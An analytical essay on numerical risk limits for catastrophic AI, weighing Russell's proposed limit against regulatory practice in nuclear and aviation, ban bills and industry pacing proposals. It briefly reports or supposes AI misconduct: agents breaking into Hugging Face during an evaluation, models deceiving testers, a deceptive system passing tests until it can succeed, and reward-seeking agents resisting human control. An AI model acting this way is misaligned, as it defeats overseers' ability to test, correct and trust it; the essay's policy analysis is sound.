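Critics answer that people can learn only from failures they survive. Engels and colleagues warn that people may get only one chance to control the first superhuman systems. Small failures help only if they happen before a catastrophe and somebody notices them. Suppose that a type of failure turns catastrophic one time in 1,000, and that developers eliminate it as soon as they notice a harmless case. The chance that a catastrophe happens before they eliminate it is 0.1% if they notice every harmless case, but about 9% if they notice only one in a hundred.

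The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a dangerous system would make small mistakes first. The 2026 incidents support the defenders, since the agents were clumsy enough that people eventually caught them. But a system capable of deceiving its overseers might behave well until it could succeed, so passing a test may be only weak evidence of safety. It is still evidence if a safe model is more likely to pass than a deceptive one. Taken literally, Navaie's claim that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment" goes too far, because no test result could then reassure anyone.

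### Evidence that grows with severity

Navaie proposes a strict standard without a numerical limit, in which the evidence for a safety claim should become more stringent as the possible failure becomes more severe and harder to reverse. He draws this principle from aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure, which he uses only as an analogy. A claim that a chatbot rarely gives wrong opening hours would need little support, while a claim that a system will not escape human control would have to survive determined attempts by independent teams to refute it.

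Navaie turns this into a research code of eight principles, with a scoring scheme that journals, funders and laboratories could apply. The code covers how researchers document their claims and who checks them, but it does not certify any system as safe. In a pilot, he looked at ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, but none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, the result suggests that this basic form of evidence is uncommon, and developers could supply it without solving the mathematical problems involved in deriving a bound.

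Navaie compares his code to the rules for clinical trials, which cannot cover every patient but still make claims about medicines more reliable. Trials have two advantages that research on AI catastrophe lacks. They measure outcomes that happen often enough to count, and a regulator can withdraw a medicine that turns out to be harmful.

Russell could accept everything in the code and still ask for his numerical limit on catastrophe risk. Two regulators could agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether to allow a release, because they can use the principle to decide which claims need more evidence but not how much is enough.

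## How low the limit should be, and who sets it

An engineer can estimate how often a dam will burst, but the people living below it cannot decide from that estimate alone whether to accept the danger. The highest acceptable chance of a disaster depends on how people value a life, future generations and the benefits they would give up, so it cannot be measured the way the risk itself can.

Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, also believed that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk, and society decides how much to accept, according to Khlaaf and West (2025) in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. A company that already knows its risk estimate has a strong incentive to call it acceptable, so Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend setting the limit in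 advance, as Kent wanted for particle colliders.

### Four ways to set a limit

Regulators have mostly compared a new risk with risks that people already take, or copied the limits of other industries. Few have systematically weighed harms against benefits. Many also require operators to keep reducing the risk even after it falls below the limit. These approaches give very different answers for an AI accident that kills 1,000 people and for the extinction of all 8 billion people.

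Many regulators limit each person's risk of death from an activity to one in a million a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk equals the probability of extinction, and the limit on that probability is also one in a million a year. An accident that kills 1,000 people somewhere in the world gives the average person a one-in-eight-million chance of being among them. The same limit would allow eight such accidents a year, which no regulator would accept. The limit works better when the risk falls on the neighbours of a plant. If all 1,000 victims came from a town of 10,000, it would allow one accident in 100,000 years.

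Starr suggested a range for nuclear power, from 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the risk of routine living, down to 10⁻⁸, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. (Khlaaf and West's quotation also gives the lower figure as 0.1 deaths per million people, which would be 10⁻⁷.) The 10⁻⁸ figure, applied to extinction, is the same as Russell's limit.

Regulators often set separate limits for accidents with many deaths, but they disagree about how low these should be. For 1,000 deaths, a survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found acceptable levels from 10⁻⁶ a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 10⁻¹¹, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. One way to extend such a limit to N deaths is

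L(N) = L(1,000) × (1,000/N)^a,

where a expresses how strongly society dislikes large disasters. If a is 1, the limit falls in proportion to the deaths. Extinction would kill 8 million times as many people as the accident, so its limit would be between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻¹⁸ a year. If a is 2, the range is about 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁵.

Russell tightens his limit much less as the number of deaths rises. If a meltdown killed 100 people, his step from 10⁻⁷ a year for a meltdown to 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁹ for extinction would imply an a of only about 0.13 to 0.25. His limits would allow 0.00001 expected deaths a year from a meltdown and up to 80 from extinction, so someone who counts every death equally would consider his AI limit far too loose.

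The British rule that operators must make risk **as low as reasonably practicable** sets no fixed number, but one can calculate the risk at which an operator could stop adding safety measures. Suppose a regulator values preventing a death at $10 million and considers a cost grossly disproportionate if it is more than ten times the benefit. The cheapest remaining safety measure costs $10 million a year and halves the risk. The developer could decline it once the annual risk fell below 2 × 10⁻⁴ for an accident that kills 1,000 people, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ for extinction. Critics call the rule vague and say it stifles innovation. AI developers would also struggle to apply it, because they seldom know how much a measure reduces the risk of catastrophe.

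Weighing harms against benefits can produce a much looser limit. Maritime regulators borrowed a ratio of benefits to deaths from the aviation industry, with benefits measured by company revenue. Revenue would miss much of what AI might contribute to science. National income is a broader measure. A House of Commons committee calculated that AI could leave Britain's economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. At an assumed £2 million per life, that gain would balance 200,000 deaths a year. A limit based on this simple calculation would allow 200 accidents a year that each killed 1,000 people, or a 0.3% chance every year that everyone in Britain would die.

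| Method | Accident killing 1,000 people | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each person's risk | 8 a year | 10⁻⁶ a year |
| Other industries' limits, lowered in proportion to deaths | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year | 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹⁸ a year |
| The same limits, lowered with the square of deaths | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹ a year | 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²⁵ a year |
| As low as reasonably practicable, with the invented costs above | 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ a year |
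| Economic benefits, Britain only | 200 a year | 3 × 10⁻³ a year |

The figures for extinction differ by a factor of more than 10²². Most of that range makes no practical difference today, because nobody can show that an advanced AI system meets even 10⁻⁸. The loosest figure does matter, because a 25% risk over 20 years (about 1.4% a year) would exceed it, but a 10% risk over a century (about 0.1% a year) would not. Someone who believes the lower estimate could therefore use the economic calculation to defend going ahead.

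But that calculation counts only people alive now. If a regulator also counted a thousand future people for each living one, the limit for extinction would fall to about 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, while the limit for the accident would hardly change. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty. One alternative is to test each option, such as release, delay or restricted access, against many plausible futures and choose one that works acceptably in most of them. Planners use this method for climate risks, but it is largely untested for frontier AI.

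### If AI makes other disasters less likely

AI might also prevent catastrophes. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei expects it to speed up biomedical research and suggests that quicker approval of the resulting treatments may help with biodefence. Some safety standards allow such trade-offs under a principle called "globally at least equivalent", by which a new risk may be acceptable if other risks fall by at least as much.

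Suppose that pandemics and nuclear war together carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and that advanced AI would halve it. By this principle, AI could add a risk of up to 0.05% a year, which is 50,000 times Russell's limit.

A developer who made this argument would have to show how much AI reduces the other risks, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence about AI's own risk. The comparison also assumes that the choice is between AI now and no AI at all. If building AI now carried a total risk of 5%, and ten years of research could cut that to 1%, waiting would avoid four percentage points of risk and add back about half a point, from ten years without AI's protection against the other dangers.

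Another reply is that the people at risk have not agreed to the exchange. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even for an operation that would improve the patient's chances. Koessler and colleagues list consent as a separate test of whether a risk is acceptable, and note that numerical limits give more weight to general welfare than to individual liberty.

Unanimous consent from 8 billion people is impossible, and governments already license reactors over the objections of some neighbours. An elected government can arguably consent for its citizens, but not for people in other countries, who would also die in a global catastrophe. Regulators can build some fairness into a numerical limit. In the United States, for example, oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits where vulnerable people are at risk, such as those in schools, hospitals and prisons.

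### Absolute and marginal risk

Many AI companies judge a model by its **marginal risk**, the risk it adds compared with some baseline, instead of its absolute risk. If criminals can already find dangerous instructions in a library, blocking a model that repeats them would prevent little harm. European transport regulators use a similar principle, under which a new system must be at least as safe as the best existing ones.

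How low the limit should be depends on the baseline. Developers use several, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. Khlaaf and West reject human performance because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a moving baseline can create a "boiling frog" effect, in which the total risk rises without anyone noticing. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, every release can pass while the risk grows almost tenfold over 24 releases.

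Comparisons with competitors can hide a risk completely. If two companies plan to release models that would be equally useful to terrorists, each can say that its model adds no risk because the other will be available anyway. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

They would generally use marginal risk, the increase over a baseline, for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, but not for new ones, such as an AI system escaping control. They also want regulators to measure the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. The marginal risk of AI escaping control is the entire risk if the baseline is a world without advanced AI, but it can appear to be zero if the baseline is a competitor's equally dangerous model.

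### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for AI are too unreliable to decide a release by themselves. They recommend that companies use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds:

1. Define the highest acceptable risk for a type of harm.
2. Model the ways in which an AI system could lead to that harm.
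3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Suppose the limit on the added risk of a successful biological attack is 10⁻⁴ a year and 20 groups a year would attempt one. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most five in a million. Experts would set the capability threshold at the level of biological skill where they expect a model to exceed that increase. If safeguards stopped 99% of the groups from getting the model's help, it could raise the chance for the rest by up to five in 10,000. But if 200 groups would try, both figures would be ten times too high.

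The limit also has to depend on how many dangers it covers. American regulators once limited each of three dangers from a rocket launch (debris, toxic gas and blast) to 30 in a million, then replaced those limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. If a regulator applied a limit meant for ten AI dangers combined to each one separately, the total risk could be ten times that limit.

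Companies might also produce artificially low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest having several outside assessors each estimate one stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no assessor estimates the total.

Under their proposal, a company could still keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk if the benefits are substantial or it has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate. Under Russell's rule, an unreliable estimate would instead be a reason to stop, because a developer that cannot show compliance may not proceed.

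### Have AI companies weakened existing standards?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism". They argue that these groups have lowered the standard for military and other critical systems by replacing established engineering terms and methods with vaguer ones. They say claims of an arms race with China and speculation about existential risk have made this seem acceptable.

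One of Khlaaf and West's examples is Google DeepMind's safety framework, which referred to a robustness target based on a safety case. In other industries, the target is set before the safety case. If a company derives the target from its own safety case, it both measures the risk and decides how much is acceptable. They also object to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when the company neither defines catastrophe nor gives a probability.

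They contrast this with the safety integrity levels that engineers use for protective functions. At the strictest level, a function may fail at most one in 10,000 times it is called on. Testers could check whether an AI system with a narrow task meets that limit.

Khlaaf and West show convincingly that AI companies have left out numerical risk limits and the public decisions behind them. How far the companies have lowered the standard is harder to establish, because nobody can compare an unstated limit with aviation's 10⁻⁹. Established industries also have gaps. For example, the FAA sets no failure rate for software.

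Their argument supports only part of Russell's position. Like him, they want numerical limits that companies do not set for themselves. But they regard claims about existential risk as speculative, and believe engineers can assess safety only for a particular use. A single limit on the probability that a general-purpose model causes a catastrophe would not meet their standard either.

### What rules and proposals ask for

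At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define the thresholds by capability instead of probability. Later rules and proposals are more specific about which harms count as catastrophic than about how likely those harms are allowed to be.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk acceptance criteria with a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for weak tests, later improvements in a model's abilities and safeguards that people get around. But developers can follow the code without stating a probability, because it accepts risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "unlikely".

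California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is mainly about transparency. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) recommends a federal definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to significant death, injury or damage. A lawyer could argue that a one-in-a-million chance of mass death is material, or that only a much larger chance is.

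The framework would apply to developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Outside evaluators would examine their models for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases if the developer's assessment or the outside evaluation found "a significant risk of catastrophic harm". Anthropic does not say what probability counts as significant.

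Amodei compares this system to the FAA's and says that the government should be able to block models with "unacceptable risks", but the proposal does not include a numerical limit like the FAA's. Anthropic also suggests that the agency should not act on its own assessment of risk, as one safeguard against overreach. Under that safeguard, the developer or a private evaluator would in practice decide how much risk is significant.

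Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 is more precise about severity. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the government could block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Department of Commerce, and a federal judge would then decide whether to halt the release. The article reports no minimum likelihood. If the bill sets none, the judge would have to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of 51 deaths is enough. Britain's ONR avoids this problem by attaching yearly probabilities to its limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people.

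*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps, the first of which is in how harms and acceptable risks are defined. The committee heard that AI companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them. It wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits, the Society for Computers & Law reports. This is close to Starr's division of labour, and it leaves ministers to set the numbers.

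The government has so far responded with principles. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed four international guardrails, including that people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting. A national limit leaves people exposed to models developed elsewhere. An international standard could address this, but the committee warned that seeking agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

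## Whether an unattainable limit is a ban in practice

Critics can use Russell's own premises to argue that the safety standard would work as a ban. A developer would have to show that a system meets the limit before building it. No method available today can show this for an advanced general-purpose system, so nobody could build one.

In Sinha's interview *AI was trained to imitate humans. It has learnt the survival instinct*, Russell considers a rule against switching on a system without convincing evidence that it will not do certain things, such as copying itself uncontrollably or breaking into other computers. He accepts that AI companies could not comply, because they probably do not know how to prevent these things. But he rejects the conclusion he attributes to them, that the public may not protect itself with a rule the companies cannot meet.

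### What the inference depends on

The inference that an unattainable limit is a ban applies only to the systems a rule covers, and it depends on when the rule applies. A rule that applied at release would let developers build and study a system they could not yet show to be safe. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, so supporters have a reason to apply the rule earlier. If it applied before training, developers would need evidence about a model that did not exist yet. They could describe their training method, safeguards and earlier models, but they could not test the new one.

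Whether a limit works as a ban or an ordinary standard also depends on the number. Suppose that a model would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe within a year if its developer's safety argument were wrong. To meet Russell's limit of 10⁻⁸ a year, the chance that the argument is wrong would have to be below one in 100,000. With a limit of 10⁻⁴, it could be as high as one in ten, which a careful developer might achieve. Russell asked Sinha whether people would tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of extinction or one in a trillion, limits that differ by a factor of a million.

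Regulators also have to decide what evidence is enough to show that a system complies. If they accepted a best estimate of the risk, as Britain's ONR mostly does for reactors, a developer might pass based on expert opinion. If they required a proven upper bound on the risk, no general-purpose system would pass today.

If the limit is out of reach only for now, the ban is temporary, and its length depends on how soon researchers find a method that can show compliance. If they have a 30% chance of finding one each year, the average wait is a little over three years, with a 17% chance of waiting more than five. If the yearly chance is 2%, the average wait is 50 years. If no such method can exist, the ban is permanent. Yao's argument from complexity theory does not establish that such a method is impossible, because engineers can design a system to be easy to verify, though nobody has yet designed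 a general-purpose AI system that way.

### Three systems under one limit

A hospital might use a model that marks possible tumours on chest X-rays for a doctor to check. The model can only take in an image and return a score. Its developer can rule out a catastrophe from this description alone, so Russell's limit would not delay it. Health regulators would still want to know how often it misses a tumour. By the rule of three, about 3,000 representative scans of tumours without a miss would support a miss rate below one in 1,000.

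Some narrow medical models are harder to clear. A model that designs proteins for new medicines might also help someone design a virus, so its developer would have to deal with misuse.

Today's leading general models would fail to meet the limit. They can write software and act on computers for hours, and some have broken into outside organisations, so their developers cannot argue that they are unable to do harm. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can reason as well as people. If the limit applied only to new training, OpenAI could keep selling Astra but could not train its replacement. If it applied to every model in use, OpenAI would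 have to withdraw a product that people already rely on. Critics who fear a ban on ordinary AI are right about models like Astra, unless the rule exempts existing models or sets a much looser limit.

A self-improving successor would be even harder to approve. In **recursive self-improvement**, an AI system repeatedly improves its own code, design and training and develops its successors without human involvement, so its developer would have to bound the risk from versions that nobody had seen. If a yearly limit of 10⁻⁸ were split equally among 12 successive versions, each would be allowed a risk of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. A developer might require each version to prove that the next one met the same specification, but none of these proofs would cover a harm that the specification omitted.

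Russell has openly supported a ban on one class of advanced AI systems. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell discuss agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than people. If such an agent's goal is to maximise a reward that people control, it has an incentive to stop them from ever withholding the reward. The article argues that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in a sufficiently capable agent. It proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents and tightly control the resources needed to build them.

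### How supporters answer

Russell told Sinha that a moratorium "could be a very short" one, because anyone who developed safe AGI tomorrow would be free to go ahead. In the same interview he said that systems built the way companies now build them look as if they will never be safe. The two statements are consistent if he means that companies should abandon the present method for good and build AGI only once they have a better one. But the moratorium would then be short only if someone found that method soon, and he gives no reason to expect this.

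Supporters also argue that makers of dangerous products normally have to show that those products are safe. Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Russell makes a commercial argument, that nobody would fly if aircraft were unsafe.

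The comparison with nuclear power and aviation supports putting the burden on developers, but not a burden that no developer can meet. The FAA avoided imposing one by setting no failure rate for software. Russell could reply that extinction, unlike a crash, would leave nobody to learn from it. This is a good reason to be stricter with AI, but it rests on the size of the harm, not on what other industries do.

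### A conditional ban and a permanent one

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for an explicit ban on developing superintelligence, which its introduction describes as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon were among the first to sign, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

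These conditions are in one way easier to meet than Russell's limit, since scientists might agree that a system was safe on evidence that could not support a figure of 10⁻⁸. They are also harder in one way, because a developer who proved that the risk was below that figure would still need public support. The statement does not specify who would decide whether there was a consensus.

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, with no way for evidence to lift the ban. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before deployment. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is unlikely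 to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The sponsors' definition changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the definition covered systems that exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity. The earlier wording might have banned a model that only equalled people at many tasks, and Brockman's description of Astra suggests this could have happened almost at once.

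Casar said that the later bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, to modify one's own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Researchers have already observed models deceiving people in tests, so the ban could still cover current models, depending on how regulators interpreted these abilities.

Britain has a similar proposal. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Andrea Miotti says that Alex Sobel, a member of Parliament, introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in Britain and require the government to seek an international ban. Miotti runs ControlAI, the non-profit behind the bill. He says a similar draft it has shared in Congress would let other AI development continue. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, prefers a conditional moratorium.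 In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he argues that governments have agreed on contentious limits before, as they did for chemical weapons.

### What critics expect to go wrong

The best-known critics mostly attack outright bans and do not consider a ban that evidence could lift. Raus, a writing fellow at the advocacy group Young Voices, argues that superintelligence has no agreed definition, that a ban would stop AI models from improving, and that China would not comply. He would rather enforce existing laws against fraud and hacking. An essay in Persuasion adds that intelligence is a subjective judgement and cannot be measured on one scale.

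The objection about definitions is stronger against Sanders and Casar than against Russell. Russell's limit is on the probability of harm, so a regulator could apply it without deciding whether a system was smarter than people. But the regulator would still have to decide which developers must provide evidence. If every developer had to, the X-ray company would at least need to explain why its product could not cause a catastrophe.

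Critics also point to lost benefits. The *Persuasion* essay argues that the AI that could help design a deadly virus could also help develop vaccines against it, and that advanced AI might protect people from asteroids or famine. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. How much would be lost under a ban depends on whether such advances need the systems it covers. A ban on superintelligence would do little to delay a vaccine that a narrow model can design, but many people could die waiting for one that requires a general system.

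A limit that only some developers obeyed might also fail to reduce the total risk. Suppose that each of five developers has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and that three of them stop. The total falls from about 5% to about 2%. The other two would have to become more than two and a half times as dangerous for the total to rise above its original level. That might happen if the three that stopped had been the most careful and the other two raced to take their place. It is less likely if the other two had mainly been copying the three that stopped, because they would then slow down too.

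Miotti's answer is to enforce a ban abroad. In Persuasion, he points out that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, that one Dutch company builds the machines needed to make them, and that satellites can spot large data centres. But he expects enforcement to become harder as algorithms and chips improve. If the computing power needed to build a dangerous system halved every year, it would fall about a thousandfold in ten years. A limit that stays out of reach for decades would be much harder to enforce than a short moratorium.

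An unattainable limit also gives developers a reason to invent numbers. NASA's managers gave an unsupported risk figure for the Shuttle, and an AI company would have far more money at stake. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, of the AI Futures Project, argue that regulators cannot safely judge models case by case, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will be. Common Dreams reported that they worry companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

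The objection was to a proposal by Amodei, but it also applies to a numerical limit if regulators feel pressure to approve something. A regulator willing to reject every application would avoid the problem, but would impose the ban that critics predict.

### Did safety goals stop American reactors?

American nuclear power might seem to show that numerical safety limits can end an industry. According to President Trump's May 2025 executive order on reforming the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

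The dates do not support blaming the NRC's safety goals for the end of the nuclear boom, which came eight years before the NRC adopted them in 1986. The goals are also policy, not licence conditions. By calculation, reactors could already meet the core damage figure that the NRC later used, since Rasmussen's 1975 estimate was only half as high.

Other rules did add to the cost. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to plants already under construction, and builders had to redo work while paying interest on their loans. But costs also rose for other reasons. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) studied five decades of American construction costs and found that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings. The two reactors that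 the order counts, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licences in 2012, and the second opened in 2024, about seven years late.

Trump's order directed the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider both its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk and its rule that exposure should be as low as reasonably achievable. The agency was to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The order also accused the NRC of protecting people from remote risks without enough regard for the drawbacks, and critics make a similar complaint about Russell's limit. But the specific changes mostly concern deadlines, procedures and radiation rules, not the numerical goals. Reactors take years to build, so it is too early to know whether faster decisions will lead to more of them.

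The nuclear record therefore shows that safety rules can slow an industry without formally banning anything. But it is weak evidence about a limit that nobody can meet, because reactor builders could calculate a risk, defend it and get a licence, and no AI developer can yet do that for a limit of 10⁻⁸.

### Tying capability to safeguards

Several people want to slow AI development without setting a limit that would stop it. The most detailed proposal comes from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay he published on 30 November. He calls a halt or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He accepts that the risks will never be zero but thinks they can be made very small. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*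 (2026) sets out the five principles that he wants in law:

1. Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally or release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. A government agency or approved outsiders test the models. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if a model poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators get nearly the same access as employees.
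4. Companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the agency can extend the wait.
5. The authorities can block a model whose safeguards do not meet the standard for its level of ability.

The waiting period ends without the developer having to show anything, so it can become a ban only if the agency keeps extending it. It gives researchers time to study a model before that model helps build its successor. The standards in the fifth principle are closer to Russell's demand. They could stop development if no safeguards met the standard for some level of ability, but Amodei gives no probability that the safeguards would have to achieve.

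Anthropic has begun applying weaker versions of these rules to itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and it has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The company says it will wait longer if its safety and security work is not good enough by then.

Critics consider the waiting periods far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. At 14 days each, the waits would total 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would add a more serious delay of 12 to 18 months. But Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that even this would let progress accelerate dramatically.

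Others doubt that Anthropic will support strong legislation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with many of the principles but notes that the company's lobbyists have so far promoted only one federal bill, which would limit the government's power to block dangerous models. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments but thinks companies could easily game them. He writes that Anthropic prepared one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its own use.

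Like Amodei's essay, published the same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for safeguards that depend on capability. Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI also wants to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if its goals match human wishes perfectly, because people might be unable to control something they could not understand. These limits could rise as safety methods improve.

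OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on **perplexity**, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gives to each word that actually comes next, then

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p).

A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Regulators could use perplexity to tell when a model had become more capable, but it doesn't measure the probability of a catastrophe. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model.

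| Proposal | What it would stop | When development could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's limit | Systems without evidence that the risk is low enough | When a developer can show compliance |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | After scientific consensus and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar, permanent ban | Development and deployment of superintelligence | Never, unless Congress changed the law |
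| Sanders and Casar, pause | Development of other advanced AI | Once a regulator and its rules are in place |
| Amodei, waiting period | Use of a much more capable model to improve its successors | After about 60 to 90 days, or longer if the agency decides |
| Amodei, safety standards | Training or deployment of a model with inadequate safeguards | When the safeguards meet the standard |
| OpenAI | Progress past a capability threshold | When a developer demonstrates sufficient safeguards |

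The proposals differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. If assessors could only place a new model's yearly risk between one in a billion and one in a thousand, the developer would have to stop under Russell's limit. The model might go ahead under Amodei's testing rule, because the authorities would have to conclude that it posed an unacceptable risk before they could block it. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out in time.
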